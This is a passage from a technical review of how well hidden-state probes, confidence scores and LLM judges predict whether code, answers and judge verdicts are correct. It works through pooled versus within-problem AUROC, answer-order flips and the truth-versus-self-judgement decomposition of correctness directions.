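| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.695 | 0.599 | 0.600 | 0.605 | 0.713 | 0.646 |

The learned subspace helps predictions for Qwen3-Coder in a new language. Across the six language pairs, the value probe beats the best predictor that doesn't use the subspace by an average of 0.042, with a 95% interval of about 0.02 to 0.06. Six random directions do much worse than the learned ones, so the gain doesn't come just from using fewer numbers. There is no clear gain for gpt-oss, and no predictor works reliably for either model when the benchmark changes.

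A subspace's control over the verdict was also a poor guide to whether the verdict was right. In some layers of gpt-oss, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict more than 90% of the time, but a value probe on the same subspace did no better than one on random directions.

The probe may have reached 0.829 for gpt-oss on LiveCodeBench by learning to trust every Yes verdict more than every No. About 80% of the programs there pass, and gpt-oss rejects half of the passing ones, so most of its No verdicts are wrong and most of its Yes verdicts are right. The published rates imply that this rule would have an AUROC of about 0.81 without using hidden states. On BigCodeBench, where fewer than half of the programs pass, the rule would get about 0.47, and the probe transferred from LiveCodeBench got 0.478. This doesn't prove that the probe learned the rule, but the rule would be a useful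 baseline for any predictor of verdict correctness. The confidence score can't use the rule because it treats a confident Yes and a confident No alike.

Program correctness is easier to predict:

| Model and predictor | LCB | LCB → BCB | BCB | BCB → LCB | Same language | New language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, confidence | 0.815 | 0.650 | 0.648 | 0.815 | 0.759 | 0.755 |
| Qwen3-Coder, probe | 0.844 | 0.656 | 0.688 | 0.697 | 0.878 | 0.790 |
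| Qwen3-Coder, value probe | 0.838 | 0.642 | 0.664 | 0.815 | 0.861 | 0.810 |
| gpt-oss, confidence | 0.723 | 0.648 | 0.646 | 0.721 | 0.696 | 0.691 |
| gpt-oss, probe | 0.793 | 0.575 | 0.649 | 0.690 | 0.859 | 0.693 |
| gpt-oss, value probe | 0.803 | 0.638 | 0.652 | 0.712 | 0.846 | 0.666 |

Confidence needs no labels and predicts almost as well in a new language. In that setting, no trained predictor significantly beats it for gpt-oss. For Qwen3-Coder, LAT and counterfactual simulation do beat it, but neither is significantly better than the other trained methods.

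In a separate test, EigenScore did poorly at predicting whether at least half of the programs for a problem pass. For Qwen3-Coder on LiveCodeBench, its AUROC was 0.504, compared with 0.877 for average confidence.

These confidence figures may understate what a judge can do, since gpt-oss normally reasons before it answers. When Campos and colleagues let it reason about 498 programs from the language sets, the AUROC of its Yes probability rose from 0.68 to 0.73. That is slightly higher than any trained predictor scored for gpt-oss in a new language, though the samples were different. The reasoning took a median of about 1,100 tokens per program.

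### Hard problems and bad programs

A predictor can have a high AUROC even if it cannot tell a good program from a bad one. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two tasks from Django, a Python web framework. An AI agent attempts each task ten times and solves the first task in nine attempts and the second in only one. A predictor that knows only these success rates gives every attempt at the first task a failure score of 0.1 and every attempt at the second a score of 0.9.

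Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. In 81 of them, a failure on the hard task correctly gets a higher score than a success on the easy one. In one pair, the success on the hard task wrongly gets a higher score than the failure on the easy one. The other 18 pairs compare attempts at the same task, so they are ties and each counts as half. The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor uses no information about any individual attempt.

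Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula. Let λ be the share of right-wrong pairs in which both answers are to the same problem. Then

pooled AUROC = λ × within-problem AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-problem AUROC.

A score based only on the problem has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. λ is 0.18 in the Django example but below 0.0007 in the larger collections of agent runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues study. With λ that small, going from guessing to perfect ranking within tasks would add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC.

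If each problem has only one answer, λ is zero, and the pooled AUROC can't show whether a score could choose between two answers to the same problem. The earlier GSM8K and MATH results have this limitation. It doesn't matter when the goal is to find errors within a fixed review budget, because knowing which problems are hard is a good way to find them.

Much of the signal in Campos and colleagues' predictors comes from the problem rather than the program. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe at the end of the prompt, before the model has written any code, has a pooled AUROC of 0.891 for program correctness. A probe on the judging pass, after the model has read the finished program, gets 0.886 on the same programs, but its within-problem AUROC, which compares programs written for the same problem, is only 0.553.

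The program matters more for gpt-oss. Its judging-pass probe has a within-problem AUROC of 0.772 in the language it was trained on and 0.609 in a new language. Averaged over the language pairs, every predictor of program correctness has a within-problem AUROC between 0.58 and 0.64 in a new language, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when all problems are pooled. The gap is similar for predictors of verdict correctness. All the trained predictors for Qwen3-Coder score about 0.62 within problems, so the subspace's advantage comes mainly from identifying problems on which the judge is unreliable.

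Other work has found the same gap outside code. Bulut reconstructed a published probe that predicts success from the first few tokens of a model's reasoning. With four tokens, its pooled AUROC was 0.849 and its within-problem AUROC was 0.496. For a certainty score based on token probabilities, *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) reports 0.801 for pairs from different questions and 0.583 for pairs from the same question.

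A judge's written scores have this problem too. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scoring answer captured 21% of the improvement that a perfect choice would give over a random one. Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and two-thirds of the comparisons were ties. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking GPT-5 to compare them directly raised the share of the improvement captured from 21% to 61%.

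A score with a high pooled AUROC may be good for deciding which problems need tests but poor for choosing which of ten programs to keep, so Campos and colleagues recommend also reporting a within-problem measure. This distinction also matters when deciding whether to stop an agent's run early. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues estimate that early stopping becomes worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93, but early monitors reach only 0.50 to 0.55. Using task difficulty to allocate compute worked better.

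### Judges that compare two answers

Direct comparison avoids ties, but the order and length of the answers can sway the judge. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) studied how much better a probe could do, using 64 open models and 14 datasets. Their main comparison covers 50 judges and eight benchmarks in which humans labelled the better of two answers. The probe predicts the human label from the judge's hidden states for both answer orders, so it produces its own verdict on the answers rather than an estimate of whether the judge is right.

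The largest gap was on the adversarial part of the LLMBar benchmark, where the worse answer is designed to look better on the surface. The judges' verdicts agreed with the human labels 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders, compared with 84.6% for the probe.

Much of the probe's 84.6% accuracy could come from answer length, since always choosing the shorter answer would give 79.9% on this benchmark. When Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and other surface features, the probe's accuracy fell to 68.6%, while a control trained on shuffled labels got 50.7%. On a subset balanced for length, the probe was right 68.4% of the time and the judges 48.2%. The hidden states therefore seem to contain useful information missing from the judges' verdicts, but 68.6% is a better indication of how much than 84.6%.

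The gain was much smaller where length was a poor guide to the right answer. The second column gives the accuracy of a classifier that uses only length:

| Benchmark | Length only | Judge, averaged over both orders | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% | 68.4% | 90.7% |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 80% | 45.6% | 84.6% |
| RewardBench, easy | 77% | 81.5% | 87.9% |
| MT-Bench | 62% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
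| Chatbot Arena | 59% | 61.6% | 63.1% |
| JudgeBench | 52% | 54.5% | 54.8% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 51% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% | 58.2% | 55.5% |

Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the length-only classifier exceeds about 75%, and otherwise averaging the verdicts over both orders. They offer this as a rule of thumb to recheck on new data, since it is based on eight benchmarks.

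They also found no advantage for the probe on two sets of answers in Indian languages, where the judge scores one answer at a time against a rubric. This is weaker evidence that verdicts are good enough when there are no surface cues to exploit, because the judges' own scores and the probe's both had close to zero correlation with human scores.

The probe needs labels from the benchmark it will be used on. Moving one from LLMBar to RewardBench 2 without new labels led to a loss of 0.29. Labels can also be used to train the judge itself. With 256 labels, a light form of fine-tuning raised average accuracy on three benchmarks from 55.0% to 72.4%, compared with 63.4% for the probe. In a different test, the probe beat full fine-tuning of a 24-billion-parameter judge by 75.3% to 65.9%, though Mukherjee and Sitaram had not tuned the training settings.

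### Verdicts that change with answer order

Averaging over both answer orders doubles the number of judgments. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026) asked whether hidden states from the first judgment could predict which verdicts would change if the answers swapped places. They tested three Qwen3 judges and Llama 3.1 8B on 534 pairs from JudgeBench. Between 31% and 50% of the verdicts flipped, depending on the judge. Repeating the original order on 100 of the pairs changed no verdicts, so random variation does not explain the flips.

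Shaik and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state just before the first verdict. They compared it with a baseline that combined the judge's stated confidence, the gap between the scores of its two verdict tokens, the lengths of the answers and the judge's choice:

| Judge | Verdicts that flipped | AUROC, baseline | AUROC, probe | AUROC, same probe method on MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
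| Qwen3 1.7B | 50.4% | 0.578 | 0.640 | 0.685 |
| Qwen3 4B | 31.5% | 0.668 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| Qwen3 8B | 37.3% | 0.776 | 0.850 | 0.853 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.3% | 0.508 | 0.621 | 0.734 |

The probes for MT-Bench were trained only on JudgeBench, so this signal transferred without new labels. That is a better result than Campos and colleagues got for verdict correctness on code, but a flip depends on the judge's own behaviour, while verdict correctness also depends on whether the program works.

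The judges' first verdicts were right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where the verdict didn't flip and on 47% to 51% of those where it did. A predicted flip is a good reason to distrust a verdict, but a stable verdict is still wrong about a third of the time. If one answer is better, a flip shows that one of the two verdicts is wrong, but it doesn't show which.

A team could judge every pair once and repeat the judgment with the answers swapped only where the probe predicts the verdict will flip. Shaik and colleagues did not measure how many judgments this would save or how many flips it would miss.

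### When to run tests or ask a person

A score for verdict correctness should not be averaged with the judge's grade. Suppose a judge rejects two programs, giving the first a Yes probability of 0.10 and the second 0.40. A probe estimates that the first rejection is 95% likely to be right and the second 55%. Averaging the two scores gives the first program 0.525 and the second 0.475, so the program that is more likely to be bad gets the higher grade.

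If *c* is the probability that the verdict is right, the correct conversion is

probability that the answer is right = *c* after a Yes, and 1 − *c* after a No.

The first program then has a 5% chance of being right and the second 45%. This works only if *c* is calibrated separately for Yes and No verdicts. In the earlier example, the judge gave 840 correct verdicts on 1,000 answers, so setting *c* to 0.84 for every verdict would be calibrated overall. But it would imply that 16% of the rejected answers were right, when the true figure was 70 out of 280, or 25%.

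A more natural use of *c* is to decide when to pay for a better check. If the check is reliable, it is worth running when

(1 − *c*) × cost of a wrong verdict > cost of the check.

If testing a program costs 10 cents and a wrong verdict costs $2, the pipeline should test every program whose verdict is less than 95% likely to be right and replace the verdict with the test result. A second judge would be less useful if it tends to make the same mistakes as the first.

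*OpenComputer* (2026) compares two ways of grading AI agents that operate desktop software. On 120 tasks, programs that directly check the application's final state agreed with human graders on 113, compared with 95 for a language-model judge. Some mistakes are nearly invisible on the screen, such as typing two values into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent cells.

*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) uses human labels to set the threshold so that the chance of a wrong verdict stays below a limit the user specifies. If the judge is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again. If it is still too uncertain, it gives no verdict and the system flags the answer for a person.

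Any such threshold depends on how well the score works on the new data. Radharapu and colleagues' probe for verdict correctness was underconfident on the easier RewardBench, so a fixed threshold there would send more verdicts for checking than necessary. Campos and colleagues consider the judge's confidence a strong baseline for choosing which programs to test in a new programming language. On a new benchmark, however, none of their predictors reliably identified which verdicts to trust, and some were no better than guessing, so a team would need to run tests on a sample of programs first.

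### Whether probes should replace judges

If hidden states contain better information than the verdict, a team could drop the verdict and grade with the probe instead. Girrbach and colleagues propose a similar approach, "Latent Judges", partly because written ratings are too coarse and inconsistent for choosing between answers. Only one of their three versions is a probe on hidden states. The other two are still judges, but they get finer scores from the judge's token probabilities, either by averaging over the possible ratings or by taking the probability of Yes.

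*JudgeBreak*, a benchmark of text quality with 95 settings, provides stronger evidence for probes. Probes on Qwen3-32B chose the better of two texts 78.1% of the time on average, compared with 70.1% for the best reward model (a model trained to score text by human preference) or GPT-5.4 judge given no examples. On creative writing labelled by experts, the probes reached 96%, while the reward models got 11% to 15%. On specialised texts such as academic reviews and advertising copy, the probes led by 85% to 57%.

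However, the probes won in only 43 of the 95 settings, so their higher average doesn't mean a probe is the better choice for a typical task. The probes also learned from labels, unlike the GPT-5.4 judge in the main comparison. Optimising that judge's prompt narrowed the gap on some tasks, but the judge still did worse than the probes on the hardest creative and specialised ones.

Labels would also have changed the creative-writing result. A reward model that is right 11% to 15% of the time would be right 85% to 89% of the time with its choices reversed, and even a small labelled sample would be enough to show this. The gap of about 80 points is good evidence that those reward models should be checked against expert labels before use, but weaker evidence that only hidden states contain the right information.

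To replace a judge with a probe, a team also needs access to the model's internals, labels from similar data and a way to choose the layer. In *JudgeBreak*, choosing the layer well added 8 points on average, but the best layer for one model architecture did not carry over to another. Where human annotators disagreed about quality, every method stayed near chance, and none scored above 57% on two of the datasets. A better grader can't fix that without clearer criteria or more consistent labels.

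## What a correctness probe reads: the truth, the model's opinion or the question's difficulty

A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones learns something that correlates with correctness in its training data. That could be the truth of the answer, how easy the question is, or the model's own opinion, since models usually endorse right answers more often than wrong ones. Any of these would give a good AUROC on ordinary test data, but the difference matters to a team that already has a judge, because a probe that mostly reads the judging model's opinion will tend to miss the same errors as the judge.

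### Four kinds of answer

To separate truth from opinion, Lu sorts answers both by the reference label and by the model's self-judgement:

| | Model says its answer is correct | Model says its answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | A | B |
| Wrong answer | C | D |

The answer 197 for 14 × 14 belongs in C because it is wrong and the model endorsed it with a probability of 0.86. Comparing A (right and endorsed) with D (wrong and rejected) can't show whether a probe reads the truth or the model's opinion, because either kind of probe should score A higher. The two kinds should give opposite orders only for B and C, which together form the conflict set. A probe that reads the truth should score the right but rejected answers in B higher, while one that reads the model's opinion should score the wrong but endorsed answers in C higher.

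Ordinary test results can hide the difference. Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers. The first is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and the second is 2 if the model will endorse the answer and −2 if it will reject it. A simple probe takes the direction from the average state in D to the average state in A, which here is (1, 2) − (−1, −2) = (2, 4). Multiplying each state by this direction gives the scores

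A: 10, C: 6, B: −6, D: −10.

If the model endorses 90% of right answers and rejects 90% of wrong ones, the probe has an AUROC of 0.99, even though it scores every wrong answer the model endorses (C) above every right answer the model rejects (B). Those pairs lower the AUROC by only 0.01 because they are 1% of all right-wrong pairs.

### How the correct-minus-incorrect direction splits

Real hidden states have thousands of numbers, but the same algebra applies. Let *o* be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, and let *s* be 1 for an endorsed answer and −1 for a rejected one. Measured from their common centre, the average states of the four groups always fit the form

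average state = *o* t + *s* m + *o s* k.

The vector t changes with correctness, m changes with self-judgement, and k covers whatever remains, for example if endorsement looks different in right and wrong answers. Filling in the values of *o* and *s* gives

μ_A = t + m + k

μ_B = t − m − k

μ_C = −t + m − k

μ_D = −t − m + k.

Subtracting the last line from the first removes k and leaves μ_A − μ_D = 2t + 2m. The direction that looked like correctness is the sum of a correctness part and a self-judgement part. Lu isolates each one by averaging over the other variable:

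correctness direction = [(μ_A − μ_C) + (μ_B − μ_D)] / 2 = 2t

self-judgement direction = [(μ_A − μ_B) + (μ_C − μ_D)] / 2 = 2m.

On the conflict set, the combined direction gives C a higher average score than B by

4‖m‖² − 4‖t‖²,

so the longer of the two vectors decides the order. In the two-number example this is 16 − 4 = 12, the gap between 6 and −6.

Most researchers who train correctness probes never collect self-judgement labels, but m gets in anyway. If the model endorses a share *p* of its right answers and a share *q* of its wrong ones, the same four averages give

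average right state − average wrong state = 2t + 2(*p* − *q*) m + 2(*p* + *q* − 1) k.

The self-judgement part disappears only when *p* equals *q*, meaning the model's opinion of its answers gives no information about whether they are right. If a model endorses 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, 60% of the self-judgement part remains.

### Lu's results on four models

Lu ran the conflict test on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. The Math domain has 5,549 problems with numeric answers, and the Movies domain has 17,856 questions about which actor played a character. Each model answered each question eight times. Lu kept questions with at least one right and one wrong answer, drew one of each, and asked the model to judge both. Lu kept a pair only if both judgments were confident, meaning a Yes probability of at most 0.3 or at least 0.7. This left 362 to 2,780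 pairs for each model and domain.

Every question supplies one right and one wrong answer, so a surplus of easy questions among the right answers cannot explain the fitted directions. That leaves truth and the model's opinion as possible explanations. Lu fitted the directions in one domain and tested them on the conflict set of the other. The last three columns give the chance that a wrong answer the model endorsed scores above a right answer it rejected, averaged over the middle-to-late layers. For a direction that tracked correctness, this chance would be below 0.5. The last column uses the usual direction, which is the average right state minus the average wrong state, fitted without self-judgement labels.

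| Model | Fitted → tested | Right but rejected | Wrong but endorsed | Self-judgement direction | Correctness direction | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Math → Movies | 143 | 370 | 0.750 | 0.700 | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Movies → Math | 168 | 1,719 | 0.670 | 0.632 | 0.653 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Math → Movies | 1,853 | 293 | 0.823 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Movies → Math | 915 | 358 | 0.572 | 0.566 | 0.567 |
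| Qwen2.5 14B | Math → Movies | 1,190 | 150 | 0.708 | 0.714 | 0.721 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Movies → Math | 1,314 | 249 | 0.781 | 0.785 | 0.788 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Math → Movies | 133 | 116 | 0.928 | 0.833 | 0.874 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Movies → Math | 104 | 221 | 0.776 | 0.559 | 0.686 |

The usual direction followed self-judgement in all eight comparisons, and all eight 95% intervals exclude 0.5. The correctness direction did so too, with one interval that includes 0.5. (Lu reports that column the other way round, as an AUROC for correctness of 0.167 to 0.441.)

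A direction built to leave out self-judgement can still follow it if t and m overlap. Within one domain, the correctness direction gives C a higher average than B by 4(t · m − ‖t‖²), which is positive when m is long enough and points partly the same way as t. This seems common. Even when Lu fitted and tested in the same domain, the correctness direction ranked the conflict set by correctness only for Llama on Math, with an AUROC of 0.693. The other seven values were between 0.219 and 0.483.

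Lu checked several other explanations for the gap between the two directions. The gap remained after adjusting for answer length and for the probability the model gave its own answer, and neither random directions nor shuffled labels reproduced it. The directions from Math and Movies also behaved similarly on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and TruthfulQA, where the correctness direction ranked the conflict cases backwards in all 16 comparisons, 11 of them clearly.

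Still, these directions contain some information about correctness. In another analysis, Lu compared answers to the same question, using all four groups. With self-judgement held fixed, right answers scored higher on the transferred correctness direction in all eight cases, but self-judgement had an effect two to four times as large. The two-number example is similar. Its probe gets every conflict pair backwards, but among endorsed answers it scores the right ones 10 and the wrong ones 6. Someone who already knows the verdict could use that difference to find the judge's errors.

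The table supports only limited conclusions. The sample contains only confident judgements on questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, so it can't be used to estimate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. For OLMo on Math, the confidence rule removed more than three quarters of the eligible pairs. Lu tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and used only simple differences between averages. A trained classifier can give less weight to a misleading direction, so the result may not apply to a probe like the small neural network of Gulati and Wunder.

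Lu's directions use hidden states from before the model sees the judging prompt, so the model's later verdict is partly predictable as soon as it finishes answering. Lu does not treat this as evidence of introspection, because the signal could also reflect how familiar or fluent the answer is.

### The opinion behind a Yes or No

Some apparent gaps between what a model "knows" and what it answers come from rounding its opinion to Yes or No. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked Qwen3 0.6B whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, but the model answered Yes every time, so its accuracy was 50%. A linear probe on the model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.964 on types of argument that were not in the probe's training data.

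Most of the missing information was available without a probe. The margin between the model's Yes and No scores, which ranks answers in the same order as p(Yes), had an AUROC of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to have larger margins than invalid ones, but all the margins favored Yes. Moving the cutoff raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. For Qwen3 8B, the probe's advantage over the margin was only 0.008.

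Comparing the probe with the margin therefore helps to diagnose a bad verdict. If the margin ranks answers well, the evaluator can adjust the cutoff. If only the probe ranks them well, the hidden states contain information that doesn't reach the output. In a task about an ant moving around a grid, Villuri and colleagues found some such information on short paths, where the probe scored 0.70 and the margin 0.59. On longer paths both were close to guessing, so there was little for a probe to recover.

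This also matters for the conflict test. A model that outputs Yes for every answer rejects no correct ones, so B would be empty in its conflict set. Before running the test, an evaluator would have to move the cutoff or find another judge.

### Predicting one model's errors from another's hidden states

If a probe reads something private to a model, a probe on a different model should be worse at predicting whether the first model will answer correctly. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They gave the same questions to two models and trained a probe on each model's hidden states to predict whether one of the two, the target, would answer correctly. The probes used the state at the end of the question, before the target had written anything.

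On the full test sets, the target model's own hidden states had almost no advantage over those of other models. When the comparison included a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the own-model probe and the best outside probe differed by at most about 0.025 AUROC, in either direction. Gemma was a partial exception on factual questions, where using its own hidden states gave gains of about 0.02. But Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting whether the other models were correct, so they may represent questions better in general.

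Shared difficulty can produce this near tie. The models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Imagine two models that each answer 600 of 1,000 questions correctly:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target right | 500 | 100 |
| Target wrong | 100 | 300 |

Suppose a probe on the second model perfectly detects whether that model will succeed, and nothing else. It gives a high score to 500 of the target's 600 right answers and to 100 of its 400 wrong ones, for an AUROC of 0.79. This is about as good as the real own-model probes on factual questions, even though this probe has no access to the target. It misjudges the target's answer on all 200 questions that only one of the two models gets right.

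Ashuach and colleagues therefore retested the probes on only the questions where the two models disagreed. They did not retrain the probes, since a probe trained on these questions could learn to predict the opposite of the other model's result. The own-model probes now did better in all nine comparisons on three sets of factual questions, but they had no advantage in mathematics.

The factual advantage of about 5% that Ashuach and colleagues describe is a share of the remaining distance to a perfect AUROC, not a gain of 0.05. When Qwen3 32B was among the outside sources, the nine gains for the three smaller models ranged from 0.015 to 0.034, and seven were statistically significant. For Gemma on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA, a gain of 0.034 closed 6.8% of the distance, which implies that the outside probe had an AUROC of about 0.50 and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. These gains are some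 evidence of private information, but a probe that relied on it alone would be of little practical use.

Part of the gap may also come from the outside probe doing badly rather than the own-model probe doing well. If the other model's hidden states indicate whether that model will succeed, they will mislead the probe where the models disagree. That would still be evidence that hidden states contain model-specific information. The own-model probe's advantage grew from about a quarter to two fifths of the way through the layers, which fits the idea that the models differ in which facts they can recall. In mathematics, the structure of a problem may matter more, and any capable model can represent that.

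*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) applies a similar standard to the broader claim that models have privileged access to their own states. In the experiments it examines, a linear probe on the input embeddings (the numbers that represent the text before the model processes it) did as well as the model's reports about itself. A probe or a self-report can therefore be accurate without using information that an outside observer lacks.

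### How much the question alone predicts

Ashuach and colleagues also reduced each question to its names and nouns and trained probes on the resulting hidden states. On the three factual datasets, these probes kept 54% to 75% of the original probe's advantage over guessing. They kept 76% on the competition problems in MATH, probably because words such as "eigenvalue" indicate the topic and its difficulty. They kept none on the simpler word problems in GSM1K, where a problem about a savings account can be easy or hard depending on the arithmetic.

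Much of a correctness probe's AUROC can come from the topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe on hidden states with the best predictor based on features of the prompt, including a category that roughly indicates difficulty. Using hidden states improved prediction accuracy by 2.4 points overall, less than the variation between test folds, and reduced it by 2.5 points on questions about obscure subjects. According to the paper, a refusal results from the model's own computation, so some hidden state must encode it. Correctness also depends on the world, and the model may not represent correctness at all.

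*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) found a somewhat larger gain in models that run the same layers several times. Hidden states from the start of a response added about 0.05 AUROC to a baseline that included question features. The paper also compared right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty fixed. The baseline picked the right answer in 52% of 73 such pairs, and adding hidden states raised this to 69% (interval 58% to 79%).

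That result may partly reflect timing, not just information about the answer itself. In a second set of 237 pairs, the right response reached its final answer later than the wrong one 78% of the time. A probe could do fairly well by detecting which response was close to finishing. Comparing answers to the same question controls for the question's difficulty, but not for every difference in how the model wrote the answers.

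Villuri and colleagues found that when models wrote free-form answers, ten surface features of the visible text matched or beat hidden-state probes at predicting correctness on new data. The problem-level effects that Campos and colleagues found in code therefore seem to be part of a wider pattern.

### An internal predictor against a Gemini judge

There is also good evidence that internal predictors can be accurate and cheap. *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025) describes Gnosis, a predictor with about 5 million parameters. Its inputs are the last layer's hidden states across the whole response and the attention maps, which record how much each token draws on every other token. Gnosis compresses both to a fixed size and estimates the probability that the answer is right. It is trained on labels from answer keys, and training it for the largest model, gpt-oss-20B,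 cost about $25 in computing.

Ghasemabadi and Niu compared Gnosis with Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. Gemini saw the question and the answer but no reference answer, wrote a short analysis and gave a score from 0 to 1. The table shows AUROC for two of the answering models:

| Answering model | Questions | Gnosis | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | Competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.84 |
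| Qwen3 4B Instruct | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | MMLU-Pro | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| gpt-oss-20B | Competition mathematics | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| gpt-oss-20B | TriviaQA | 0.83 | 0.74 |
| gpt-oss-20B | MMLU-Pro | 0.75 | 0.78 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gnosis on two of the three sets of gpt-oss answers and on the trivia answers of the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, so Ghasemabadi and Niu's claim that Gnosis consistently outperforms large external judges is too strong. It is still impressive that such a small predictor came close to a large judge, especially on MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions not in its training data. But Gnosis was trained on thousands of labelled answers from the model it was scoring, while Gemini had none. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also old by now, and a current judge would probably do better.

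Reading the whole response seems to improve predictions of correctness. For Qwen3 1.7B, a probe on only the final answer token had AUROCs of 0.86, 0.71 and 0.69 on the three sets of questions, compared with 0.95, 0.87 and 0.80 for Gnosis. Lu's directions also use only one token, so a predictor like Gnosis might find information about correctness that Lu's method can't.

However, the experiment can't show whether Gnosis reads truth, opinion or difficulty. Ghasemabadi and Niu did not test conflict cases, and none of their baselines uses only the question. Their mathematics set mixes contests of different difficulty, so recognising the harder contests would help Gnosis predict which answers are correct. Gnosis was also nearly as accurate after 40% of a response as at the end. It may detect faulty reasoning early, but a measure of difficulty would give the same result.

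The signal also does not seem to be very specific to the model that wrote the answer. Ghasemabadi and Niu used a predictor trained with Qwen3 1.7B to score answers from Qwen3 4B Thinking. Its AUROC in mathematics was 0.93, close to the 0.96 of a predictor trained on the 4B model itself. This is useful for a team that wants one predictor for a family of models. It also fits Ashuach and colleagues' finding that most of what predicts success is available from outside the model.

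### Internal signals that correct each other

One way to compensate for an imperfect probe is to add other internal signals. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, combined four kinds from Qwen3.5 9B: hidden states, token probabilities, attention, and measures of how much each layer changes the model's running state. They trained a detector on every combination and merged a selected few of these detectors. A larger Qwen model labeled the answers by comparing them with reference answers under three different prompts, and its labels matched a human's on 98 of 100.

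Hidden states were the best single signal by a wide margin, but the others were partly complementary. Each was right on between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong. Suppose the hidden-state detector is wrong on 200 of 1,000 answers and a weaker detector is wrong on 250. An exact copy of the hidden-state detector would be right on none of those 200 answers, and the weaker detector would be right on 150 if the two detectors' errors were independent. A third to a half of the 200 is 67 to 100, which is between the two.

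Benefiting from these corrections is harder than it looks. If the weaker detector corrects 100 of the hidden-state detector's 200 errors, it shares the other 100, so its remaining 150 errors are on answers that the hidden-state detector got right. Following the weaker detector at every disagreement would fix 100 errors and introduce 150 new ones. A combined detector has to learn when to trust each signal, which limits the gain. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the largest gains from combining signals were 0.016 to 0.021 AUROC over hidden states alone, on datasets that the detector had not been trained on. Combining signals brought no clear improvement on familiar data with retrieved passages in the prompt.

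Text-only classifiers scored within a few points of the combined detector on familiar datasets. On two new datasets with retrieved passages, a fine-tuned text classifier fell to AUROCs in the low 0.60s, while the combined detector stayed at about 0.90 or higher. The internal signals therefore contain information that is more stable across datasets than the answer's wording.

That stable component could still be the model's opinion, which also transferred best in Lu's experiments. Liu and colleagues found that the four signals make partly different errors from one another, but their comparisons don't show whether those errors also differ from the errors in the model's self-judgement. Like Ghasemabadi and Niu, they did not score their detector separately on cases where the self-judgement was wrong, so all four signals might miss the same confident mistakes.

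### Scoring the probe where the judge is wrong

A team can run this missing test on its own data. The team needs answers with reference labels, its own judge's verdicts, and scores from a probe that was not trained on those answers. In the earlier example of 1,000 answers, the judge passed 90 wrong answers and rejected 70 right ones. These 160 errors are the conflict set. If the probe usually scores the 90 wrong answers above the 70 right ones, it agrees with the judge where the judge is wrong.

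This comparison identifies what the probe reads, but it shouldn't be the only measure of the probe's usefulness. On the conflict set, where every answer the judge passed is wrong and every answer it rejected is correct, the judge's own p(Yes) would get an AUROC of 0 for correctness because it is higher for every passed answer than for every rejected one. Random scores would get 0.5 and so rank above p(Yes), even though p(Yes) may be a good predictor of correctness overall and random scores have no predictive value.

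To measure the probe's usefulness, the team should compare right and wrong answers that got the same verdict from the judge. Among the 720 answers the judge passed, the team should check whether the probe scores the 90 wrong ones lower than the 630 right ones. Among the 280 it rejected, they should check whether the probe scores the 70 right ones higher than the 210 wrong ones. The probe from the two-number example would fail the conflict test completely but pass both of these checks perfectly. The team should also compute p(Yes) and a text-only baseline within each group to see whether they separate the answers just as well. If there are several answers per question, the team can compare answers to the same question to see how much of the result is due to difficulty.

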